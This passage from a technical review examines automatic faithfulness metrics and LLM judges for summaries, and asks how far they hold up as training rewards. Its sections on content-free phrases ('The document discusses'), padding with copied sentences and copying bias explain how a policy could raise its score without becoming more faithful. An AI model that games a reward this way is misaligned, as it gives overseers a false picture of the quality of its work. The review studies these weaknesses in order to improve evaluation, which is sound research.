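| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

LongDocFACTScore leads where the annotators saw retrieved excerpts but falls far behind where they had the whole article. The samples are small and the summaries came from different systems, but one would expect this pattern if the LongSciVerify labels miss the same errors as the metric. On LongEval, counting shared word pairs did nearly as well as LongDocFACTScore, with a tau of 0.26. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their metric favours summaries that copy from the source.

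### How much context a claim needs

Mujahid and colleagues applied retrieve-then-score to six metrics and varied the window $w$. Their texts were science fiction stories, human rights judgments and, in a collection called ScholarQABench, sets of computer science papers. They also gave MiniCheck, the same 7B model as above, the full document. The table shows average scores for unaltered summaries:

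| Metric and texts | $w=0$ | $w=1$ | $w=2$ | Full document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, legal | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 | – |
| SummaC-Conv, legal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | – |
| MiniCheck, legal | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| MiniCheck, stories | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| MiniCheck, ScholarQABench | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

AlignScore is a metric trained on entailment and several related tasks. Its score on legal texts nearly doubles when each retrieved sentence comes with the two sentences before and after it. SummaC-Conv's score hardly changes, probably because the metric splits the excerpt back into single sentences. MiniCheck's scores rise sharply when it is given the full source, which suggests that much of the support for the claims lay outside the retrieved excerpts.

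The study had no human labels, so higher scores are not necessarily more accurate. A longer premise also gives a model more chances to accept a claim wrongly. But people wrote the story and legal summaries, and most sentences in them are presumably faithful. Bishop and colleagues had found that the window made almost no difference (tau was 0.605 without neighbours and 0.610 with one on each side), but their annotators had also judged from short excerpts.

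Labelled evidence for wider context comes from Lattimer and colleagues. Their method, SCALE, cuts the source into chunks of 512 tokens, asks a language model whether each chunk implies the summary sentence, and takes the maximum:

$$\text{SCALE}(C, s_j) = \max_{1 \le i \le N} P(c_i \text{ entails } s_j),$$

where $C$ is the set of chunks $c_1, \dots, c_N$. On the television scripts, which average about 6,000 tokens, one version of SCALE had an AUC of 76.1%. SummaC-Conv had 50.9% and Schuster's sentence-by-sentence method 42.2%, so neither was better than guessing. The three methods use different underlying models, which may explain part of the gap. But SCALE's own results also improved sharply as the researchers enlarged the chunks to about 1,000 tokens, and there only the amount of context changed.

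### Unstable scores and broad claims

Mujahid and colleagues also tested whether the metrics give stable scores when only the wording changes, as earlier work had done for short documents. GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways meant to preserve the facts: paraphrasing the text, simplifying its sentences, substituting synonyms, using a smaller vocabulary, condensing the summary, introducing logically equivalent negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source.

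Several metrics' scores changed substantially. On the legal summaries, paraphrasing lowered AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.38, and simplification raised SummaC-ZS's from 0.38 to 0.47. MiniCheck's average changed by no more than 0.01 under five of the seven edits. Inserting a sentence from the source raised the scores of five of the six metrics, as expected when a copied sentence is included in an average.

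On the negated legal summaries, MiniCheck's score fell from 0.84 to 0.40, and that of UniEval, another of the six metrics, fell from 0.82 to 0.39. The study counts these drops as failures, but in its published example, a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics became a statement that they do not. An automatic check classed 54% to 68% of the negated sentences as contradicting the original summary, against about 5% at most for any other edit. Mujahid and colleagues attribute the high rate partly to checking sentences one at a time, but the example suggests a simpler explanation, that GPT-4o often changed the facts. If so, the lower scores from MiniCheck and UniEval were correct, and the metric that failed was AlignScore, whose score rose slightly on the negated story summaries.

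Without human labels, all these figures measure how much a score moves and cannot give the rate at which a metric is wrong. The same limit applies to the study's finding on broad claims. For each summary sentence, the researchers averaged its similarity to every sentence in the source:

$$\text{breadth}(s_j) = \frac{\cos(\mathbf{e}_j, \mathbf{e}^D_1) + \dots + \cos(\mathbf{e}_j, \mathbf{e}^D_n)}{n}.$$

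A high value indicates a general statement that touches on much of the text, and a low value indicates a specific detail. Scores fell as claims became broader on the legal texts and, to a lesser extent, on the stories. Mujahid and colleagues suggest this is because the evidence for broad claims is spread over several passages. On ScholarQABench, many metrics showed the opposite trend, especially UniEval and MiniCheck. Several papers there may repeat the same general claim, so one excerpt can support it completely. If that explanation is right, the difficulty comes from scattered evidence rather than breadth itself. A reward built on these metrics would then discourage general conclusions about a single long document, even correct ones.

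### Using the structure of the text

Cutting a source into fixed-size chunks can split an argument in the middle. Zhong and Litman instead divide the source according to Rhetorical Structure Theory, which represents a text as a tree of clauses and the relations between them. Their program cuts it at the tree's main branches, then divides any piece that is still too long.

They also change how sentence scores combine. In 3,138 labelled summary sentences, most types of error were more common in sentences with several linked clauses. Sentences with errors also had lower "depth scores", a measure of how prominent a sentence is in the text. For a sentence with entailment score $s_i$, depth score $x_i$ and a clause tree of height $h_i$, the adjusted score is

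$$s_i^{*} = \Big(s_i^{\,1+(\bar{x}-x_i)}\Big)^{1+\alpha h_i},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the summary's mean depth score and $\alpha$ a setting that Zhong and Litman fixed at 1. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, an exponent above 1 lowers them. For a sentence of average depth, a score of 0.80 stays at 0.80 if $h_i=0$ and drops to 0.51 if $h_i=2$. A score of 0.99 drops only to 0.97, so the formula mainly penalises doubtful sentences that are also complex.

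Results on human-labelled data were mixed. With an older MiniCheck model as the scorer, the new segments raised AUC on one set of scientific papers from 78.7% to 85.2%, and adding the new weights raised it to 86.3%. On summaries of several news articles, the segments lowered AUC from 57.7% to 44.8%. With AlignScore as the scorer, AUC on 50 legal summaries fell from 73.5% to 59.4% with the segments but rose to 76.6% with the weights alone. If the weights were used in a reward, a policy could also raise its score by breaking complex sentences into simple ones without correcting anything.

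### Judges that read the whole source

Language models can now read a whole book at once, which makes retrieval optional. *LongNovel* (2026) tests them on summaries of Chinese novels and English book chapters, with sources from 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. Half of the summaries contain errors. Balanced accuracy, in percent, was:

| Judge | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
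| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 57.5 | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the task | 77.5 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 31.0 |

DeepSeek-v4-flash did not get worse as sources got longer, so a decline is not inevitable. The decline for GPT-5.2-chat may be chance, since only 100 summaries were available at the longest setting and its 95% confidence interval there runs from 65% to 82%. MiniCheck, which was steady in the stress test, did no better than guessing even at 16,000 tokens. Some scores are below 50% because the researchers counted unusable outputs as wrong. Models supplied most of the labels, and two people checked 204 of the 600 test summaries. Stronger judges existed by late 2026, so the table probably understates what the best of them can do.

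Retrieval sometimes did slightly better than reading the full text. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2-chat scored 83% with retrieved passages and 81% with the full text, but DeepSeek-v3, an older model, scored 51% with retrieved passages and 68% with the full text. The retrieval method divided each summary into short segments and rejected the summary if any segment failed, so a judge that makes more mistakes per segment ends up rejecting nearly every summary.

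Models that could see the whole text also had trouble with claims that condensed long passages. In *LongNovel*, some models could not recognize a correct general description of a series of actions or conversations. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which had readers write pairs of true and false claims about 67 recent novels, found that models often gave inaccurate explanations even when their verdicts were correct. In *CLIPPER* (2025), though, training on 19,000 synthetic examples raised one model's accuracy on claims about books from 28% to 76% on the paper's own test set.

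A model that accepts long inputs also may not use all of them reliably. Liu and colleagues' encoder accepts 32,000 tokens, but in a controlled test it could reliably use evidence only up to about 2,000 tokens away and struggled beyond 4,000.

An agent can instead search the source as a person would. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) built one for legal cases that often exceed 100,000 tokens. It used at least 36% fewer tokens than methods that read the whole case, with competitive results. The agent checks whether a summary covers the key facts, which matters because the twelve models they tested were more prone to omit key information than to invent it.

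A judge that searches a long source still depends on what the search returns. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether claims in papers written by AI research agents could be traced to their sources, using entries that a separate program had retrieved. Claude recognised 95% of the 158 traceable claims but also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, and all 19 cited the wrong source. A long record makes this mistake easier because it is more likely to contain a similar number that belongs to something else. A combined check accepted a claim only if both the program and Claude did, and 51 of the 52 held-out claims it accepted were traceable. But it recognised only 54% of the traceable claims, so as a reward it would deny credit to almost half of them.

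## Edits that mislead the scorers

With a long source, a scorer may go wrong because the evidence isn't in its input. Short texts allow a more direct test, in which researchers change a few words in a summary and score it again. The score should drop if the edit makes the summary unfaithful, and stay about the same if the edit is benign, meaning that it changes the wording but not the facts. Many scorers fail on both kinds of edit.

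### One wrong word

BUMP, by Ma and colleagues, contains 889 minimal pairs based on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. Annotators inserted an assigned type of error, such as a wrong name or time, for 693 of the pairs, and could insert any single error for the other 196. In one pair, two football clubs want to boost their quota of homegrown players, and the altered summary replaces "homegrown" with "foreign". FactCC did not score the altered summary lower than the original.

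These are the results of six of the twelve metrics on the 693 pairs, in percent. Guessing would give 50 in either column.

| Metric | What it relies on | Consistency | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | Probability of the summary given the article | 91.9 | 60.1 |
| DAE | Entailment of single grammatical relations | 87.9 | 63.7 |
| QAFactEval | Generated questions and answers | 84.0 | 71.5 |
| SummaC | Entailment between sentences | 68.4 | 55.9 |
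| ROUGE-2 | Shared word pairs | 67.2 | 53.2 |
| FactCC | Entailment by the whole article | 59.5 | 57.2 |

SummaC, which did so well on older benchmarks, is barely ahead of counting shared word pairs.

BARTScore can be excellent in one column and poor in the other because its scores vary far more from one article to the next than they do when one word changes. A rough calculation gives the proportions. Suppose the scores of faithful summaries follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and inserting an error lowers a score by $d$ on average without changing the spread. Suppose also that the size of this drop varies between pairs with standard deviation $\tau$. Then

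$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{Consistency} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. BARTScore's results imply that an error costs about $0.36\sigma$, a small drop compared with the ordinary differences between summaries, but a regular one, at $1.4\tau$. For SummaC the drop is only $0.21\sigma$ and also irregular, at $0.48\tau$, so in almost a third of the pairs the score does not fall at all.

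The AUC figures may be slightly too low. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original summaries contain errors, but the AUC calculation treats those summaries as faithful. The errors don't affect consistency, because the altered version is still worse than the original.

Consistency nevertheless overstates how well a metric would work as a reward. A policy's answers to one question share a source, which removes some of the spread in scores, but unlike minimal pairs, they differ in length, wording and content. A metric's performance at ranking such answers probably falls between its two results.

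Errors that people invent are also harder to catch than the ones summarizers make. Most AUCs were between 50% and 70% on BUMP, but between 70% and 84% on a comparable set of machine-written summaries. The freely chosen errors could be especially subtle. One article described thieves who entered a vault through the shaft of an elevator shared by several businesses. When an annotator changed "communal elevator shaft" to "private elevator shaft", only four of the twelve metrics scored the original summary higher, compared with nine when another annotator changed the elevator shaft to a staircase.

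### Wrong statements made of the right words

All twelve metrics ordered the 693 pairs less accurately when the error was intrinsic (misrepresenting the article) than when it was extrinsic (adding to it). Ma and colleagues' explanation is that an extrinsic error usually introduces a word the article lacks, whereas an intrinsic error can consist entirely of the article's own words. Consistent with this, ROUGE-2, which only counts shared word pairs, ordered 77.7% of the extrinsic pairs correctly and 57.1% of the intrinsic ones. SummaC's gap was smaller (74.0% and 70.3%), so it does use more than shared words. SummaC did worst, at 46.9%, on pronouns and other references that point to the wrong person or thing, which is expected because it compares single sentences.

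Entailment models have a known tendency that would make intrinsic errors hard for them to detect. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that the models learn to accept any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise. Such a model would conclude from "The doctors visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctors. This shortcut usually gives the right answer in training. In MNLI, the researchers counted 2,158 pairs that it gets right and only 261 that it gets wrong. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can get them right by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

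McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 test pairs from templates, half of them built so that the shortcut fails. Four models trained on MNLI got nearly all the other half right, but their accuracy on the pairs where the shortcut fails was mostly below 10%. BERT, the strongest of the four, accepted every sentence in which the subject and object were swapped. Other work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attributed much of the failure to the training data. Adding examples like those in the test to that data reduced the problem.

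### Antonyms, numbers and names

Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021), in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, wrote a program that makes such edits. It replaces a verb or adjective with its antonym, alters a number or date, swaps a name, or deletes a clause or prepositional phrase. One antonym edit, for example, has children decorating eggs on the lawn of the "black house". The researchers applied each of the four edits to six collections of sentences and ran six checkers on the resulting 24 test sets.

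The accuracy figures look dramatic. A version of the language model RoBERTa trained on MNLI was right about 92.9% of sentences copied from articles and about 12.4% of the same kind of sentence with an antonym inserted. But a copied sentence is always faithful, so accuracy there is the share that the checker accepts, while on the antonym set it is the share that the checker rejects. Converting everything into the percentage of sentences rejected makes the comparison easier:

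| Sentences | FactCC | DAE | BERT (MNLI) | RoBERTa (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the article | 27.5 | 33.0 | 23.5 | 7.2 |
| Copied, with an antonym | 34.9 | 34.8 | 28.5 | 12.4 |
| From human-written summaries | 59.4 | 22.3 | 22.9 | 47.9 |
| From human-written summaries, with an antonym | 63.2 | 25.4 | 39.8 | 52.3 |

An ideal checker would have values near 0 in the first and third rows and near 100 in the other two. For most of these checkers, reversing the meaning of a word raised the rejection rate by less than eight points. FactCC's accuracy on the human-written summaries seems to improve after the antonym edit, from 40.6% to 63.2%, because FactCC was already rejecting most of these heavily paraphrased sentences before the edit.

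Chen and colleagues also reviewed 140 of FactCC's mistakes on earlier datasets. The largest group, 31.4%, consisted mostly of faithful sentences that FactCC rejected because they left out a detail, such as Phil Rudd being a rock band's drummer. Another 17.0% involved names and what they refer to, and 11.8% involved complex paraphrases. In 9.8% of cases, the error was in the human label.

Faults of this kind are easy to fix one at a time. FactCC's original training data contained swapped names but no antonyms. On one set of news summaries, FactCC's accuracy stayed at about 86% when the program swapped names, but it caught only 13% of the antonyms. The researchers then retrained it on half of the original data plus about 35,000 edited examples. The retrained version caught 80% of the antonyms on that set, while a version trained only on the same half of the original data caught 9%. Retraining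 hardly changed its accuracy on the unedited summaries. But the same program made both the training and test edits, so the gain may not extend to errors that nobody thought to include.

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) tested whether scores keep falling as errors accumulate, by inserting one, two or three errors into reference summaries from three datasets. The ten metrics tested were based on word overlap, embeddings, missing words or generated questions, and none were based on entailment. On BBC summaries, the question-based metric FEQA fell from 27.9 to 15.8 after three errors involving names and other entities, but only to 26.1 after three errors of other kinds. ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, rose slightly with each added non-entity error. Changing "increased" to "decreased" in a sentence about Scotland's renewable energy output does not change the score from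 ROUGE-L, a related measure.

Gabriel and colleagues also compared the metrics with human labels on 250 machine-written BBC summaries. FEQA, which had done well on the inserted errors, had a correlation of 0.04 with the amount of error, which is close to zero and in the wrong direction. A metric can therefore do well on artificial errors and still be useless on real ones.

### Corrections and paraphrases

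*GO FIGURE* sets five conditions for a good metric. The metric should have upper and lower bounds, fall as errors increase, respond to every type of error, work across domains and agree with human judgments. None requires the score to stay the same when the facts are unchanged.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested for this with six metrics. QuestEval generates questions, and SummaC-Conv is the version of SummaC with learned weights. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained to judge factuality or perform related tasks (their MiniCheck is an older, smaller model than the 7B version used on long documents). ChatGPT-DA prompts a general language model, here GPT-4o-mini, to rate a summary's consistency with its source.

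They first trained a small neural network to see how well surface features alone could predict human verdicts, without reading for meaning. The features were how many word pairs and names the summary shares with the source, how similar their sentence embeddings are, how many of the summary's words and sentences are new, and how much shorter it is. They then used this network to sort other summaries by difficulty. A summary was easy if the network predicted the human label correctly with reasonable confidence, and hard if the network was wrong and its prediction was not among the least confident fifth. Summaries with low-confidence predictions, right or wrong, formed a middle group.

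All six metrics had their highest AUC on the easy summaries and did worse on the hard ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped sharply, while UniEval, MiniCheck and ChatGPT-DA dropped less. This suggests that the metrics rely on the same surface features as the network that sorted the summaries, but the sorting exaggerates the effect. If an annotator mislabels a summary whose surface features point to the right answer, the network's correct prediction looks wrong and the summary counts as hard. Labelling mistakes therefore collect in the hard group, where they would lower even a perfect metric's score.

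Ramprasad and Wallace ran a cleaner test using edits. They took summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and then corrected with as few changes as possible. They also had a GPT-4 model rewrite summaries in eight ways meant to keep the facts. Mujahid and colleagues later used much the same rewrites on long documents. A sound metric's score should rise after a correction and barely change after a rewrite.

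SummaC-Conv and QuestEval scores did not rise meaningfully after human corrections. SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore scores changed too much after benign edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after those edits than after corrections. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised most metrics' scores at least as much as a real correction did. MiniCheck and UniEval also often gave lower scores when a rewrite introduced a negation. In one example, "The author mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" became a statement that the author "did not realize" the test was on a different day. A shortcut that links negation with contradiction, like the one McCoy and colleagues describe, would produce this drop. Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the rewrites, so some of them may have changed the facts. ChatGPT-DA was the only one of the six metrics that reliably scored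 corrections higher while staying fairly steady under the other edits.

### Phrases without content

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise the scores. They looked for word pairs typical of the top-scoring fifth of summaries for each metric. The pairs they found included "the document" and "document discusses", which they combined into the fragment "The document discusses". They also wrote a sentence, worded slightly differently for each metric, asserting that the summary agrees with the document.

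SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored these phrases on their own more than 0.2 higher, on average, than the real summaries they replaced. Appending a phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a human correction did for the metrics that noticed corrections. The gain was often larger than the difference between summaries by small models and summaries by large ones such as GPT-4. ChatGPT-DA hardly reacted. Ramprasad and Wallace chose the following examples for their clarity, so they are more extreme than the averages:

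| Metric | Original claim | Score | Phrase alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | Byte pair encoding has benefits for confidentiality | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | The PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on November 29, 2013 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | Water exhibits "structural memory" | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

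For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is almost exactly the average of the two separate scores, so the whole gain in these two examples came from averaging. Padding a summary with copied sentences raises its score in the same way. Taking the minimum instead would remove that gain, but it would not fix the more basic fault, which is that a fragment with no content scores 0.98 by itself. SummaC-Conv and AlignScore scored the combined text above the average, so aggregation alone does not explain their results.

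### When the source contradicts the judge's knowledge

ChatGPT-DA is steady, but it relies on a large language model trained on many facts about the world, all of which a judge of faithfulness should ignore. Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs true claims from Wikipedia with false variants, to test whether GPT-4o-mini could ignore such facts. Each false claim comes with a rewritten article that supports it.

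The judge should give the higher score to whichever claim the article supports, which is the true claim for a real article and the false claim for a rewritten one. GPT-4o-mini got the order wrong in 0.2% of cases with real articles and 3.1% with rewritten ones. The average gap between its scores for supported and unsupported claims also narrowed significantly with the rewritten articles. Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that the model sometimes relies on what it learned in training instead of the article. The rewriting may also have left traces of the true version in some articles, which would make the false claims less well supported.

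An error rate of 3% is small compared with the failures of the other metrics, but these errors all favour what the judge learned in training. This does little harm when the source is an encyclopedia article, since the judge is usually right. It matters more when the source is fiction or reports something that changed after the judge was trained. A policy rewarded by such a judge would then sometimes get a higher reward for repeating common knowledge than for reporting what is in the source.

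### The advantage of copying

A summary that copies its source is usually faithful, so a metric that rewards copying is right most of the time. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly copying and faithfulness are connected. They sorted training examples into quarters by how many of each summary's words appear in the source, trained one copy of the same summarization model on each quarter, and had annotators judge the output. On news headlines, the model trained on the least copied quarter took 50% of its words from the source, and annotators called its headlines faithful 72% of the time. For the model trained on the most copied quarter, those figures were 87% and 89%. On how-to articles, the models' faithfulness ratings ranged from 68% to 91%.

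The four results form a curve that shows how much faithfulness copying alone can produce. Ladhak and colleagues call any improvement above the curve "effective faithfulness". Some earlier gains do not meet this standard. A method that discards training examples the model finds improbable had raised faithfulness on headlines from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of copied words from 76.1% to 79.6%. Interpolating between the two nearest points on the curve gives a faithfulness of about 87.8% for copying alone at that level. High faithfulness is possible with less copying, however. When the researchers used human judgments to pick the freest faithful wording for each headline, faithfulness was 98% with only 64% of the words copied.

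Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied copying within a single model. While the model chose among possible summaries, they multiplied a summary's probability by a penalty for each run of copied words,

$$\lambda_h(|f|) = 2^{-|f|^2/h^2},$$

where $|f|$ is the length of the run and $h$ the length at which the penalty is one half. With $h=4$, a copied run of four words halves the probability and a run of eight divides it by 16. Using the inverse of the penalty encourages copying instead. The researchers collected human verdicts on 10,200 summaries from 17 such settings. For a model trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, they were as follows, with rewording measured on a scale from 0% for pure copying to 100%:

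| Rewording | Judged faithful |
|---|---|
| 9.7% | 94.8% |
| 17.6% (no penalty) | 91.2% |
| 43.5% | 87.0% |
| 70.8% | 76.7% |

Training data also mattered. At 50% rewording, the trend line for this model is at 84.4%, while the line for a model trained on the BBC summaries is at 56.7%.

Some preference for copied text is therefore justified, but the metrics favor it too much. Dreyer and colleagues compared PGConv, an older system that copies almost everything, with BART, which rewords about three times as much. People judged nearly the same share of summaries faithful for both, 92.5% for PGConv and 91.2% for BART. The FactCC scores were 90.7% and 75.9%, while the DAE scores, 93.3% and 92.6%, were much closer to the human judgments. To offset the advantage of copying, Dreyer and colleagues propose an adjusted score, $(2F + A)/3$, where $F$ is faithfulness and $A$ is the degree of rewording.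 BART leads on this score, 66.4 to 63.5, but the double weight on faithfulness is a convention, and another weight could reverse the order.

DAE has the same bias on single summaries. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) compared metric scores with human ratings and with density, the average length of the passages a summary copies. DAE and FactCC both tracked copying more closely than faithfulness. Across 16 summarization systems, DAE had a correlation of 0.38 with the human ratings and 0.76 with density, while FactCC had correlations of 0.36 and 0.59.

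This bias causes errors when copying no longer separates good systems from bad. In judging which of two systems was more faithful, DAE agreed with people on 80.4% of all pairs, and density alone agreed on 81.0%. Among systems that were both highly faithful and fairly free in their wording, DAE was right for only 37.9% of pairs and FactCC for 38.3%, both worse than chance. Durmus and colleagues then trained a new metric so that its internal representation of a summary carried as little information about density as possible. It was right for 59.2% of the pairs in this group and 85.3% of all pairs, so removing the bias did not reduce overall accuracy. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, still found a bias against heavily paraphrased text in five newer metrics.

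### Whether such edits are a fair test

Ramprasad and Wallace discuss the objection that nobody built these metrics to grade "The document discusses" as a summary, or sentences that a program has filled with antonyms. Machine learning models often become unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and a fault that appears only on such inputs need not invalidate comparisons between ordinary summarizers. Ramprasad and Wallace answer that people present the metrics as suitable for any document and summary, so it is hard to say which inputs fall outside their intended use. The fragment "The document discusses" also came from word pairs in summaries that already scored well.

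The objection has some weight as a defence of using the metrics in evaluation. A standard summarizer, for instance, would be unlikely to produce the errors in BUMP. But the objection fails when a metric becomes a reward, because the policy then produces the inputs. Suppose a few of a policy's summaries happen to end with a remark about what the document discusses, and the remark adds 0.1 to their scores. Training will make the remark more frequent, whether or not anyone considers it a proper input, and the KL penalty will only slow this down.

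Training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes, so a flaw in a scorer is more dangerous if ordinary prose triggers it than if it takes a bizarre string of words. Ordinary summaries already contain copied sentences and stock phrases about the document, so a policy will produce both early in training.

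## Whether newer judges have outgrown these faults

Many of the scorers in these tests are small and old. SummaC's entailment model has about 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and DAE's has 110 million. Someone choosing a judge for a reward in 2026 would probably pick a newer one with billions of parameters. If newer judges don't make the same mistakes, the record of those mistakes may predict little about what a policy will learn.

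Small size doesn't explain the old results, however. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested an entailment model with 11 billion parameters on ten datasets, and its balanced accuracy averaged 61.0%. SummaC-ZS averaged 67.9%, and their own model, with 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7%. When trained without the synthetic examples, their model averaged 59.9%.

### How the newer judges work

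AlignScore (2023) stayed small but learned from more kinds of data. Its 4.7 million training examples came from seven tasks, including question answering and fact verification, all recast as judging whether one text aligns with another. It follows SummaC's zero-shot rule but compares each summary sentence with source chunks of about 350 words instead of single sentences.

Tang and colleagues trained MiniCheck on only 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them synthetic. They thought earlier checkers overlooked some of the facts in a sentence and were poor at combining evidence from several places, so they built the synthetic examples to require both skills. One starts from a Wikipedia claim that more than 5,000 migrants from a caravan had taken shelter in the Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people. A language model splits the claim into two facts and writes two sentences for each fact that support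 it only when combined. For the stadium's capacity, one sentence gives the original figure of 1,500 and the other states that renovations doubled it.

GPT-4 then writes a news paragraph containing all four sentences, and further paragraphs that each omit one. Pairing the paragraphs with the full claim and its two parts gives these labels:

| Paragraph | Full claim | Over 5,000 at the stadium | Capacity of 3,000 |
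|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing omitted | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Renovation omitted | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Original capacity omitted | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Size of the caravan omitted | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

The number 3,000 never appears in the paragraph that supports the full claim, so looking for matching numbers would give the wrong answer. Each claim also appears with both labels, so its wording alone gives no clue to the correct one. Omitting a sentence often leaves the claim supported, and the researchers discarded 53% of these altered paragraphs for that reason. When they checked 80 finished examples by hand, about one label in five was wrong.

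*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter language model to write out its reasoning and an explanation before its verdict. The model first learned from a larger model's explanations, filtered for correct labels, usefulness and variety. The researchers then trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to one prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. An answer earned one point for the right verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led an untrained model to the right verdict. An explanation that merely states the verdict could probably earn that last point too. *ThinknCheck* (2026) also trains a compact verifier to reason briefly before answering yes or no.

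A prompted language model needs no special training. The developer gives it the document and the claim, and asks whether the document supports everything in the claim. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models, and adding nine worked examples improved all but one of them. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer set questions with probabilities instead of writing text.

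### Scores in late 2026

Tang and colleagues also assembled LLM-AggreFact, now a standard benchmark for these judges. It combines human-labelled claims from summaries, answers to search queries, Wikipedia and other sources. The current version has 29,320 test claims in eleven datasets, and a judge's score is the unweighted mean of its balanced accuracy on each dataset.

As of 15 November 2026, the highest published average was 79.45%, for nimble-v4-max, a decision model from Bespoke Labs. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for a system that combines three models. They sell the system, but they ran the test set only once, on a version they had frozen beforehand. Their 95% confidence interval, 78.5% to 80.5%, also includes the scores of the next four models, Clef, Decider, Jev and d1-ultra. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports a separate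 test in which Jev scored 78.6%, almost the same as its leaderboard score of 78.7%.

The 2024 version lacked one of the eleven datasets, so a fair comparison over time has to leave it out. On the ten shared datasets, the scores in percent are:

| Judge | CNN summaries | Wikipedia claims | ExpertQA | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 51.1 | 62.8 | 55.2 | 67.9 |
| AlignScore | 52.4 | 66.0 | 58.3 | 70.4 |
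| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 69.9 | 72.2 | 59.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 66.7 | 80.4 | 59.2 | 75.3 |
| nimble-v4-max (2026) | 67.6 | 87.1 | 60.4 | 78.4 |
| GauntletScore (2026) | 76.5 | 81.9 | 60.0 | 78.7 |

The best average has risen by only about three points since GPT-4. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions from specialists, scores have hardly changed. Hobbs and Hinson tested a general-purpose frontier model on its own on a tenth of the claims, and it scored 79.6%, so using a stronger model did not raise scores above this plateau.

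Scores can be much lower on cases chosen for their difficulty. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries by ten language models, favoring passages whose summaries five popular detectors often disagreed about. On the resulting 660 summaries, the best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 57.7%. GPT-4o had 56.3%, and three versions of MiniCheck had between 50.5% and 55.0%. The selection lowers the scores of the five detectors used to make it, because at least one must be wrong whenever they disagree. GPT-4o was one of the five, but GPT-4-Turbo and MiniCheck were not.

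Adding human-annotated examples to the prompt made a large difference. With such a prompt, GPT-4o reached 79.5% on FaithBench and o3-mini-high reached 84.0% in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Much of the early failure may therefore have come from a lack of information about what the annotators counted as unfaithful.

### How far to trust the labels

The annotators had trouble making that distinction themselves. Most of FaithBench's 11 annotators were experts in detecting such errors, and they could label a departure from the source as "unwanted", "questionable" or "benign". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.68 when separating unwanted errors from acceptable text, and 0.58 with "questionable" as a third category. Agreement reached these levels after they discussed their disagreements, and was sometimes as low as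 0 in the first round. *VERISCORE* (2024) examined nine disputed claims from a similar exercise and attributed the disputes to misread evidence, ambiguous wording, long and complex claims, and evidence that supported a claim only indirectly.

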